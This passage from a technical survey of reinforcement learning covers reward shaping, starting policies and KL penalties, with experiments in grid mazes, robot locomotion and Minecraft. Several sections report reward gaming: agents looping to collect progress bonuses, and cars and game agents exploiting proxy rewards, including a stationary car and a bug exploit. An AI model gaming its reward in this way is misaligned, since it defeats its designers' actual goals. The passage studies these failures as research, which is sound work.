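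They explain this by noting that if all estimates start at the same value Q₀, the first try of an action raises its estimate only when the step's reward, including shaping, exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and all estimates starting at 1, a step must earn more than 0.05 to raise the estimate. If a good step earns less, the agent will avoid it next time.

To fix this, they add a constant to every non-terminal potential. For example, a potential of 1 in every state lowers every reward by 0.05 at this discount factor. They tested starting values of −1, 0 and 1 in a grid where only the goal earned a reward. For each starting value, the agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only with the matching constant.

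The remedy worked less well when every step gave a reward of −1. The matching constant then lowered the non-terminal potentials by about 20. Since terminal potentials have to stay at zero, ending an episode anywhere brought a large one-off reward. Some runs learned very quickly, but others got stuck returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an episode. The best policy was the same throughout, but these agents did not find it in the time they had.

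### Adding a constant to every reward

In *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* (2022), Sun, Han and colleagues studied an even simpler change, adding the same number b to every reward. If episodes never end, this adds b/(1 − γ) to the value of every action, so the order of the actions stays the same.

Adding a constant to every reward can still change how the agent explores, because a new network's estimates are typically near zero whatever the true values are. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the designer subtracts 0.5 from every reward. The true values drop by 50, so the network's first estimates are far too high. The estimates for actions the agent has tried soon fall below those for untried actions, which encourages exploration. Adding a positive constant makes untried actions look worse than familiar ones, so the agent keeps choosing the familiar ones.

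Sun and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward helped DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, to explore in the Mountain Car problem and four grid-navigation tasks. Adding a positive constant helped agents that learned from fixed recordings, where unfamiliar actions are risky because the agent cannot test them. A popular curiosity bonus made DQN explore worse until they shifted the bonus below zero. At the start of training this bonus is positive nearly everywhere, so it acts like pessimistic starting values. Sun and colleagues had no theory for choosing the size of the constant.

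Müller and Kudenko object that the analysis leaves out terminal states. In the three-state example, adding 0.2 to every reward makes going straight to the goal worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.28. Moving back and forth between A and B forever is worth 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the best policy changes. The designer can avoid this by using a potential of −2 at A and B and 0 at the goal. This adds 0.2 to the reward for each move between A and B and 2 to the reward for the last step. Going straight to the goal is then worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9, which beats looping by 0.9, as it did under the original reward.

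### What changes with a neural network

Part of Wiewiora's argument still holds in deep learning. Suppose the agent's estimate is the network's output plus a fixed term Φ(s). Training this agent without shaping produces the same errors and weight changes as training the network alone with shaping. A constant shift is even easier to implement, because the designer can add it to the output layer's bias and leave every other weight unchanged.

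But designers rarely pre-initialise a network like this. They usually train it to produce the desired values, or copy weights from another task. Either method also changes the network's internal features, which affects how it generalises from later experience. Two networks with identical outputs at the start can therefore learn quite differently from the same data.

Generalisation causes another problem, because updating a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. A starting value may therefore be lost before the agent reaches that state, whereas a table entry keeps its starting value until the agent tries that action. Müller and Kudenko found that untrained networks mostly gave values between −1 and 1 on their two test problems. They did not try to match these values, partly because updates for other states can change them, and corrected only for the constant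 reward on each step.

Even this rough correction had large effects. In Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 per step, the agent learned faster than without shaping when the constant was zero or negative, but its performance was close to zero when the constant was positive. In Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of -1, the agent solved the task reliably only when the constant was 0 or 1, and 1 worked better.

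Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for nonlinear networks, or for policies that depend on the absolute level of the values. The argument that shaping is harmless because it is "only initialisation" is therefore sound for tabular methods but needs testing when the agent uses a network.

### Starting policies and the actions they leave untried

Policy-gradient methods have no comparable equivalence between starting point and reward. In Q-learning, a higher starting value adds a term to the error, just as a reward does. A starting policy instead determines how often the agent tries each action, and that frequency multiplies the reward's effect on learning.

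Two actions are enough to see the effect. Suppose they earn rewards r₁ and r₂, with r₁ the larger, and the policy picks the better action with probability p. A softmax policy stores a preference θ for each action and chooses in proportion to exp(θ). By a formula in Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, the gradient for an action's preference is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The average here is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂, so the gradient for the better action is

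p × [r₁ − pr₁ − (1 − p)r₂] = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

At p = 0.5, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25. At p = 0.0001 it is about 0.0001, so the gradient towards the better action is 2,500 times smaller. With a reward difference of 1, a learning rate of 0.4 and exact gradients, the policy takes about 135 steps to reach p = 0.5 from p = 0.01, and about 12,500 steps from p = 0.0001.

In practice, an agent estimates the gradient from its own attempts instead of computing it exactly, and it tries an action with probability 0.0001 about once in 10,000 attempts. If the driver always went left round the table, the door robot's cloned policy might give the right-hand route a probability this low.

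A starting policy can cause this trouble even if it doesn't come from demonstrations. *Zero Collapse* (2026) examines problems with a large region where every action earns no reward. With one common method of randomly initialising a network's weights, most runs began in this region and never left it. Moving the initial actions towards the region with informative rewards gave the agents something to learn from, although some later drifted back and stopped improving.

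With three actions, a policy can move away from the best action before moving towards it. Mei and colleagues used rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, with two starting policies that both chose the worst action 94% of the time. The first policy chose the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, and the second policy reversed these. The first policy was close to optimal after 100 steps, while the second needed more than 7,000 to escape from the second-best action, even with exact gradients.

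The same formula explains why. Under the less favourable start, the average reward is about 0.15, so the best action's preference grows in proportion to 0.01 × 0.85 and the second-best action's in proportion to 0.05 × 0.75, over four times as fast. As the second-best action becomes more likely, the average rises towards 0.9. The best action is then only 0.1 better than average and is chosen even less often than at the start.

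Mei and colleagues proved that exact softmax policy gradient eventually converges to an optimal policy from any starting policy of this kind, provided training covers every state. But convergence can be very slow. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems with many states where, even from a benign start, the number of steps needed is the number of states raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). In practice, the starting policy can therefore determine which optimum an agent reaches within its training budget, although the objective is the same for every start.

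### Choosing between equally good policies

A starting policy can also determine which of several equally rewarded behaviours an agent learns. Suppose two routes to the door are equally short, so any mix of them is optimal. The cloned policy takes the left route 60% of the time and the right route 10% of the time, and fails otherwise.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that policy-gradient training tends to choose the mix closest to the starting policy. They measure closeness by KL divergence, the average of log[π(a)/π₀(a)] over the actions that the new policy π takes, where π₀ is the starting policy. When rewards are 0 or 1, the closest perfect policy gives failing actions zero probability and keeps the others in the same ratio as in the starting policy. The robot would go left 86% of the time and right 14%.

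They tested the idea on a small network that had to tell odd digits from even ones, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Even without an explicit KL penalty, reinforcement learning reached high accuracy with a smaller shift from the starting network than supervised training on arbitrarily chosen correct labels.

Their proof uses an idealised form of training that alternates between keeping the successes and fitting the policy to them. Under plain softmax gradients, however, Mei and colleagues' formula implies that the preference for the more common of two equally good actions grows faster, so the left route's share would keep growing past 86%. In both cases the robot's preference for the left route comes from the driver, and no one could have predicted it from the reward alone.

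### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

A KL penalty towards the starting policy makes that policy part of the objective. For a single choice among several actions, the agent maximises

Σ π(a)r(a) − β Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. We can find the best policy by asking when no small transfer of probability from one action to another would help. This requires the derivative with respect to π(a) to be the same for every action:

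r(a) − β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β = constant

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation in full. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, before it was used with language models.

Suppose the starting policy chooses a mediocre action with probability 0.99 and a better one with probability 0.01, and their rewards are 0.5 and 1. At β = 0.5, the two weights are 0.99 × e¹ ≈ 2.69 and 0.01 × e² ≈ 0.074, so the best possible policy under the penalised objective chooses the better action 2.7% of the time. Further training at this β would not raise that share. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.99 × e⁵ ≈ 147 and 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220, and the best possible policy chooses the better action 60% of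 the time.

The penalised objective is the same as giving each action a reward of r(a) + β log π₀(a), plus a bonus for keeping the policy random, so the starting policy π₀ acts directly as part of the reward. At β = 0.5, the better action's reward falls from 1 to −1.30 because the starting policy rarely chose it, while the mediocre action's reward of 0.5 hardly changes. Unlike a potential, this added reward depends on the action, so the invariance theorem does not guarantee that the original best policy stays optimal.

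An action that the starting policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that weakening the penalty moves the optimum only towards the best action that the starting policy supports. A softmax network never gives a probability of exactly zero, but rare actions need a large reward advantage to become likely. At β = 0.1, an action with an initial probability of 0.0001 needs a reward 0.92 higher than that of a single alternative to reach a probability of 50%. Actions with equal rewards keep their original proportions at every β because the exponential factor cancels. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* stresses that the target distribution depends jointly on the reward, the reference policy, and the type and strength of the penalty.

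The designer may want the objective to change in this way. The people who drove the door robot presumably steered round the vase, although the task reward doesn't depend on the vase. A KL penalty discourages the robot from abandoning their habits, whether those are precautions, like avoiding the vase, or quirks, like taking the long way round the table. Designers also use the penalty to keep training from erasing skills, and a later section describes a Minecraft run without it.

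### Stopping early, and moving the reference

A short training run without a KL penalty can look like a finished run with one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the path of an idealised method called mirror descent. After t rounds with step size η, the policy is proportional to π₀(a) × exp(tηr(a)), which is the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/(tη). In the example above, an unpenalised run stopped at tη = 2 would choose the better action 2.7% of the time, the same as a finished run with β = 0.5. With more training the two would differ, because the unpenalised policy would choose the better action more and more often, approaching 100%. Real training follows this path only roughly, but the comparison is a reason not to treat a policy's closeness to its starting point as proof of what its objective was.

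Penalising a policy for moving away from a good starting model doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps that model's strengths. Huang and colleagues measure a starting model by its coverage, the expected number of tries it needs to produce a best answer. They construct a problem where the starting model needs at most six tries on average, yet a basic policy-gradient method first drives the best answer's probability down to almost zero, even as the average reward rises at every step. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the target result gets closer to the optimum. A KL penalty to the starting model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal result pulls the policy back strongly only after the best answer has almost disappeared.

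Their solution keeps the penalty strong but regularly resets its reference to the latest policy. Each round then multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r(a)/β). In the two-action example with β = 0.5, if every round is solved exactly, the better action's probability rises from 1% to 2.7% after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. Huang and colleagues prove that, for policies that adjust weights on fixed features, versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets avoid the exponential delay. The resets also remove the original starting policy from the long-run objective. Two training runs may therefore both report a KL penalty with β = 0.5, but with a fixed reference the best policy stays near the start for good, while with resets the penalty only limits how far the policy can move in each round.

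## Experiments that change only the reward

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but an agent with limited training may never find it. To see what agents learn in practice, researchers can vary only the reward and keep the starting network, learning algorithm and amount of training fixed. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did this with PPO in two small mazes. They registered their conditions, measures and main statistical tests in advance. They trained ten agents from different random seeds for each combination of maze, view and reward, for a total of 160 runs.

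### Two mazes and four rewards

Both mazes come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing agents. The agent starts in one corner and has 324 steps to reach the opposite one. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening separates the two corners. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a small patch of the grid, either 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. The reward for reaching the goal is between 0.1 and 1, and is higher the sooner the agent arrives.

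One group of agents received only this task reward. Two groups also received potential-based shaping, with a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. One of these groups used the straight-line distance, through walls and lava, and the other used the shortest path an agent could walk. A fourth group received a bonus whenever the straight-line distance shrank but no penalty when it grew, like the door robot's progress bonus. The table gives each group's average success rate over the whole of training, so faster learners score higher.

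| Maze and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-way bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not run |
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not run |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava maze. Its advantage over the task reward alone had a p-value of 0.007 with the smaller view, after correction for multiple comparisons, and 0.0499 with the larger view, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference in the lava maze, and it slowed learning in SimpleCrossing with the smaller view.

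Agents with only the task reward mostly failed in the lava maze because they couldn't find the gap. With the larger view, 61% of their episodes in the first 50,000 steps ended in lava, but after about 100,000 steps most failures were timeouts. At the end of training, the agent had not crossed the line in 88% of those timeouts. The shortest path runs through the gap, so the shortest-path potential rises along the route these agents were missing. The straight-line potential often rises towards the lava instead. In SimpleCrossing with the larger view, agents soon succeeded almost every time without shaping, so there was little for it to improve.

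All 20 agents with the one-way bonus failed to learn and went round in loops in nearly every test episode. Stepping forward and back takes six actions, including the turns, and repeating this forever earns a discounted return of up to about 2.0, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. In an episode that timed out, these agents collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, while agents with the straight-line potential collected 2.05 to 2.50. Both rewards use the same distances, so the failure must come from the missing penalty for moving away. The looping agents also died least often in the lava maze, in only 8% of early episodes, so a designer who looked only at deaths would have preferred them.

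### Early deaths in the lava

Because terminal states must have potential zero, stepping into the lava can earn more shaping reward than a good step towards the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that shaping would therefore raise the death rate early in training, and it did. Over the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava under the task reward alone, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the rates were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. The straight-line potential probably causes more deaths than the shortest-path potential because it also draws agents up to the lava where there is no gap.

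Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to prevent these deaths by lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in every cell next to the lava. The early death rate was 56.3%, and the agents learned no faster. The rule about terminal states explains why this change cannot deter the agent. The agent loses 0.118 in reward (slightly less with discounting) when it enters a cell beside the lava and gets it back when it leaves, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava. The gap is also in the same row as the lava, so the agent has to pass through penalised cells to reach the goal.

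Most of these deaths happen during training and don't appear in the finished policy. They do little harm in a simulator, but a physical robot that fell down the stairs in half its early episodes would be too damaged to finish training.

### The runs that never learned

The 0.65 in the table for the shortest-path potential covers both the seven agents that learned SimpleCrossing with the smaller view and the three that never did. All ten agents trained with only the task reward learned it.

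As an earlier section described, negative potentials add a small reward on every step, even when the agent stands still. The agents in the three failed runs may have been looping to collect it. Discounting cancels this advantage over a whole episode, but PPO learns from batches of individual steps and from estimates that give most weight to the near future. In these runs, an episode that timed out earned 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal.

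Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether the per-step reward caused the loops by adding 1 to every non-terminal potential. Standing still then earns a small negative reward instead of a small positive one, while the ranking of policies stays almost the same. If the explanation were right, the loops should have disappeared, but they were about as common as before, at 47% of test episodes compared with 41%. Two of the ten new agents never learned.

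The per-step reward therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, the shift also changed the reward on the last step, which makes the test less decisive. An agent entering the goal now received a shaping penalty of nearly 1, which cancelled most of the task reward. The shift may have removed one obstacle to learning and added another. Khabibullaev and Dandekar chose this test after seeing the first results, and they treat it as exploratory.

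They suggest two other causes but haven't tested either. One is that PPO's critic has to predict the return including shaping, which depends on where the agent is in the maze, and a 5-by-5 view may not reveal that. The other is that the training program's automatic rescaling of rewards may interact badly with the size of the shaping terms.

The first of these would also bear on a question they had registered in advance, which was whether shaping helps more when the agent's view is small. It might, because a potential computed from the full map gives the agent information it cannot see. They measured how many steps successful agents needed to get from the crossing to the goal, and found no detectable difference in the benefit of shaping between the two views.

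### Using the agent's own estimates as the potential

A shortest-path potential requires a map, which designers often don't have. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. Adamczyk and colleagues compared ordinary DQN on 40 Atari games with versions that used six values of η between 0.5 and 10, with five seeds for each. With the best η chosen for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6.

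This comparison favours shaping, because it sets each game's best score from six shaped settings against the score from a single unshaped one. Some of the gain may also come from a higher effective learning rate. The paper proves that, for a simple method of learning state values, this kind of shaping produces the same updates as dividing every reward by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η. The best overall setting was about η = 2, which would amount to tripling the learning rate. DQN learns action values, for which the equivalence includes an extra regularising term, so the learning rate may not explain all of the gain. Testing an unshaped agent with a retuned learning rate would show how much it explains.

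The gains also came at values of η larger than those covered by the theory that motivated the method. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that learning converges for positive η below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is only 0.005 at a discount factor of 0.99. They found that larger values also worked well in small grids, where they could check the solution exactly, but they leave the reason as an open question.

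### A running robot with direct and potential-based rewards

Robot designers usually reward good posture directly, by giving the robot a reward at every step for standing upright or keeping its body at a certain height. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared this practice with potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid that had to run. A baseline reward encouraged the robot to match a commanded speed and turning rate, and penalised falls, jerky movements and high torques. Three shaping terms favoured an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. The direct version added each term's value to the reward at every step, while the potential-based version added the change in that value since the previous step.

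They trained ten agents with each version and ten with the baseline reward alone, and scored all of them on the baseline reward. The agents trained with potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and reached slightly higher final scores. Their runs were also more consistent, with a variance of 0.946 between runs, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline reward.

Agents trained with only the baseline reward tended to run with their legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues think this stance made falling less likely early in training, and the agents kept it even though it later caused falls in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected it. Potential-based shaping can thus change the policy an agent ends up with, in this case by steering it away from a poor one it would otherwise have learned.

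Robots trained with direct shaping ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' target of 0.60, while those trained with potential-based shaping ran at 0.639 metres. The target was only a guess about good running posture, but direct shaping led the agents to optimise for the target itself.

Direct shaping was also more sensitive to its weights. When Jeon and colleagues raised the direct reward for an upright torso, the robots gave up some of the baseline reward to earn it, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based terms gave similar results at weights from 0.1 to 10 times the normal value. Jeon and colleagues consider this lower sensitivity the main benefit of potential-based shaping, because designers spend much of their time adjusting such weights.

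Their shaping was not exactly potential-based. They left the discount factor out of the shaping terms because training was unstable with it, although the agents themselves discounted at 0.99. We can work out how much this matters by splitting the reward:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99 Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01 Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is exact potential-based shaping, and the remainder is a direct reward with 1% of the weight. For the upright torso, that remainder has a weight of 0.01, compared with 5 in the direct version. The guarantee no longer strictly holds, but the leftover incentive is 500 times weaker, which is consistent with the robots' insensitivity to the weights.

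### Rewards that help early and matter less later

More recent robot experiments often start from a pretrained model that already completes many tasks, so a dense reward adds less. *AtomicRL* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three rewards on ten simulated manipulation tasks, each with several stages. Every run started from the same pretrained robot model, which was deliberately left weak by giving it few demonstrations. With PPO, the final success rate was 78.2% with a reward only for finishing the task, 80.2% with a reward for each completed subtask and 81.8% with a dense reward for estimated progress.

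They repeated the comparison with their own variant of PPO, which limits how much a failure in one subtask counts against the subtasks completed before it. The success rates were 87.8%, 89.4% and 89.0%, so the dense reward no longer came first. The order of the three rewards is uncertain, because testing on 500 episodes alone gives each figure a standard error of 1 to 2 percentage points. Changing the algorithm had a larger effect, between 7 and 10 points under every reward.

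Zhang and colleagues observed that the dense reward sped up early learning, when successes were rare, but helped less as the policy improved. They suggest that a persistent progress reward may eventually dilute the signal from finishing the task and encourage small local gains.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a quite different system. Their robot policies practise inside a neural network that generates video of what would happen next, so a second network has to judge success from the generated images. They compared a small image classifier that reported only success or failure with a vision-language model that rated progress from 0 to 10. The progress ratings gave faster learning at first, but both versions ended at about the same level. The vision-language model also made practice about three times slower, so a dense reward of this kind saves time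 only if it cuts the amount of practice by more than two thirds. Jiang and colleagues used the simple classifier for their main experiments.

If a shaping reward is useful mainly at the beginning, a designer can remove it gradually. This is called annealing. The training reward becomes

task reward + w × shaping reward

where the weight w falls during training, often in a straight line. Zhang and colleagues annealed their progress reward in this way and reached 89.6%, compared with 89.0% at a constant weight. That difference is well within the sampling error.

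Annealing doesn't require the shaping reward to be potential-based, because once w reaches zero the agent is training on the task reward alone. But by then the agent may have learned the wrong behaviour. In the three-state loop from earlier, the agent gets a bonus of 0.3 each time it arrives at B. With a discount factor of 0.9, looping beats finishing as long as the bonus is above about 0.21. If the designer reduces the bonus steadily to zero, looping stays best for the first 30% of the schedule. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 0.02, so looping stays best for the first 93%. An agent that has practised looping for that long may rarely try the step into the goal, and a policy-gradient method learns very slowly about actions that the policy rarely takes.

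A designer can also change the reward in one step. In *NFQ2.0* (Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller, 2025), an agent learns to swing up and balance a pole on a physical cart. Training uses a shaped cost by default, but the paper describes ways to switch during training to a cost that measures only the time taken. The agent learns from a growing store of recorded transitions, and because the cost depends only on the transition, a program could in principle recalculate it for the whole store after a switch. PPO discards its old batches, so it has to collect new experience under the new reward.

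### Wrong rewards and more capable agents

In the experiments so far, the designers were content with the task reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when the training reward is slightly wrong. They wrote a true reward for each of four simulated problems, trained agents on an imperfect substitute called a proxy, and measured the true reward the agents obtained. Then they made the agents more capable while keeping the proxy the same.

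The problems were controlling automated cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. The nine proxies were flawed in different ways. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Others replaced a quantity with a related one, such as using average speed instead of average commuting time. One measured the right thing in too small an area, by monitoring speeds only near a motorway junction.

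Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the problem. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of these cases, the fall was sudden and came with a visible change in behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

The traffic example shows how a reasonable proxy can fail only for a capable agent. An automated car has to join a busy motorway from a slip road, and the reward uses average speed as a proxy for commuting time. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway could keep up their speed, but the passengers in the stationary car never got to work. Anyone who had tested only the smaller networks would have concluded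 that average speed was a good enough proxy.

In the epidemic simulation, the proxy reward left out the political damage caused by restrictions. An agent with a larger network imposed restrictions sooner, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues' true reward penalised early restrictions for their political damage. The outcome is worse only if one accepts the size of that penalty, so it is a more debatable failure than the stationary car.

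Other kinds of capability gave similar results. When the automated cars could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Larger networks did not make the outcome worse, but longer training did, although both rewards rose together at first. In most cases the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, so a high correlation is poor evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise.

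Greater capability sometimes helped. Pan and colleagues rewarded some Riverraid agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned more points. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

Potential-based shaping does not prevent these failures, because it preserves whatever policy is best under the original reward. The results also make the comparisons in this section harder to interpret, since nearly all of them used a single network size. A bonus that looks harmless with a small network may be harmful with a larger one that can find the loop.

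### Rewards written by language models

Designers increasingly ask a language model to write the shaping reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tests this practice in nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a description of each task and wrote a short program to compute the reward, and a PPO agent then trained on that reward. In DoorKey-8×8, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without shaping and in 58.3% on average with a reward the model wrote in response to a single request.

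The results behind that average varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across ten seeds. Some rewards worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. One of the bad ones gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step, so the agent walked in circles collecting this reward and solved the task about 5% of the time. In other cases, the language model got the interface wrong, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for the agent's actions.

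Generated rewards also lowered success rates on some tasks. In a small maze with lava, the rate fell from 64.4% without shaping to 38.2% with shaping, and in a four-room maze it fell from 27.2% to 19.9%. Hand-written rewards did not help in the four-room maze either.

The researchers then let the language model revise its reward up to three times. After each short trial run, the model received the results and an automatic diagnosis, such as a warning that reward was high while success was low. The success rate in DoorKey-8×8 rose to 97.6%. In KeyCorridor, where the agent must find a key in a corridor of rooms, it rose from 31.2% to 86.7%.

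Further experiments suggest that much of the benefit came from telling the language model in advance what tends to go wrong, rather than from the diagnosis. When the model received the results with no diagnosis and no advice, success in KeyCorridor was 11.5%. With a fixed list of common mistakes, but still no diagnosis, it was 70.7%. In a stricter comparison, the first request already included that list and a full description of the interface. Revision then gave no statistically clear improvement for any of three language models on either task, although ten runs per comparison may be too few to detect a moderate benefit.

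The automatic diagnosis also did damage in two simulated running tasks. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and repeatedly warned of reward hacking. The language model responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working.

### What can differ when only the reward differs

If two groups of agents have the same starting network, algorithm and training budget, and enough runs, a difference between them must come from the change of reward. But a new reward can change several things at once. The shortest-path potential, for example, gives the agent information about distance and also draws on a map the agent cannot see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that they could separate these effects by giving the critic the shortest-path distance directly, without any shaping. If those agents learned as fast as the shaped ones, the speed would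 be due to the information rather than the form of the reward.

The size of a reward matters as well as its form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports that agents given a curiosity bonus with a weight of 0.1 solved a small version of the DoorKey task in about 15% of episodes, while those given the same bonus with a weight of 0.01 solved it in every episode. Testing only the larger weight would have made the bonus look useless on this task.

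Designing a reward can also take training episodes that the comparison doesn't count. In MiniGrid, the three rounds of revision added as many as 1,500 trial episodes to the 3,000 of normal training. Agents without shaping that trained for all 4,500 episodes still reached only 4.7% in DoorKey-8×8, so extra training doesn't explain the gain there. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, extra training explains the whole gain. Agents trained on the standard reward scored 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600, while the original revision procedure scored 525, also using 1,600 in total.

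Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't show how well a reward-design method works in general. The researchers took five generated rewards for DoorKey-8×8 and trained agents on each, using the same five seeds. They attributed about 96% of the variation in success to the choice of reward and almost none to the seed. Someone who tested a single generated reward with many seeds would get very consistent results, good or bad, and learn little about the next reward the language model would write. In Hopper, the choice of reward accounted for only about 7% of the variation. These shares are rough estimates because each task had only 25 runs.

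Success rates also don't measure how an agent succeeds. Jeon and colleagues found no significant difference, on average, in how well robots trained with direct and potential-based shaping followed commands. Only a separate measurement showed that the two groups ran at different heights.

Each of these results was obtained with only one kind of starting policy. The shortest-path potential raised average success in the lava maze from 0.56 to 0.84 for agents that began with random networks. The dense reward in *AtomicRL* added less than 4 points for a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The tasks, algorithms and measures differ too much to attribute this contrast to the starting policy. Testing that explanation would require an experiment with both kinds of start under both kinds of reward, as in the Klask benchmark.

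## Experiments that change only the starting policy

A different starting policy can make an agent learn faster, change its final score, or lead it to earn the same score in a different way. For the door robot, a cloned start might bring the success rate to 90% in a tenth of the usual time, or raise the final rate from 90% to 98%. A cloned robot and one trained from scratch might also both reach 98%, with only the cloned one always going left round the table. A learning curve would show the faster learning or the higher final rate, but not the preference for going left.

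### Four training runs in Minecraft

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) compared several starting policies under one shaped reward. The task was to obtain a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft within ten minutes of entering a new world. An agent has to collect wood, make tools from wood, then stone, then iron, and dig deep enough to find diamonds. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes to obtain the pickaxe, and Baker and colleagues were the first to report agents that obtained one.

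The agents used a mouse and keyboard, like human players, and chose 20 actions per second, which made random exploration nearly hopeless. An agent already facing a tree must choose the attack action 60 times in a row to collect one log. If it chose that action at random half the time, it would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

The starting policies came from online videos, which show what players saw but not which keys they pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid people to play while a program recorded their actions. On about 2,000 hours of these recordings, they trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts an action from the video frames before and after it. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a general Minecraft policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning. They trained this policy further, also by behaviour cloning,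 on videos of the first minutes of a new game to produce an "early-game" policy.

All runs used the same reward for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. For example, up to eight logs earned 1/8 each, a crafting table earned 1, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8. The reward isn't potential-based, because the agent keeps what it earned for an item after using the item up. But only a limited number of each item counted, except for diamonds and diamond pickaxes, so an agent could not earn unlimited reward by collecting logs.

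| Starting policy | KL penalty | Final reward | What the agent obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost 0 | Occasional sticks |
| General | Yes | About 13 | Items up to furnaces and iron ore |
| Early-game | Yes | 25 | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game | No | At most 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The agent with the general start collected iron ore and built furnaces but never learned to smelt the ore into iron. Baker and colleagues think the general policy was too unlikely to smelt anything, even when it had the materials. This fits the policy-gradient formula from an earlier section, in which an action's probability multiplies the reward's effect on learning. With the early-game start, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal managed 57% and 15%, but they made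 the diamond pickaxe more often, in 12% of episodes.

The reward could also mislead an agent. After making a wooden pickaxe, an agent can earn the reward for cobblestone fastest by digging straight down and leaving its crafting table behind. But it needs a crafting table to make the next item, a stone pickaxe, so learning the fastest way to get cobblestone makes the next step harder. Baker and colleagues give this example but did not test how much the problem held back any of the runs.

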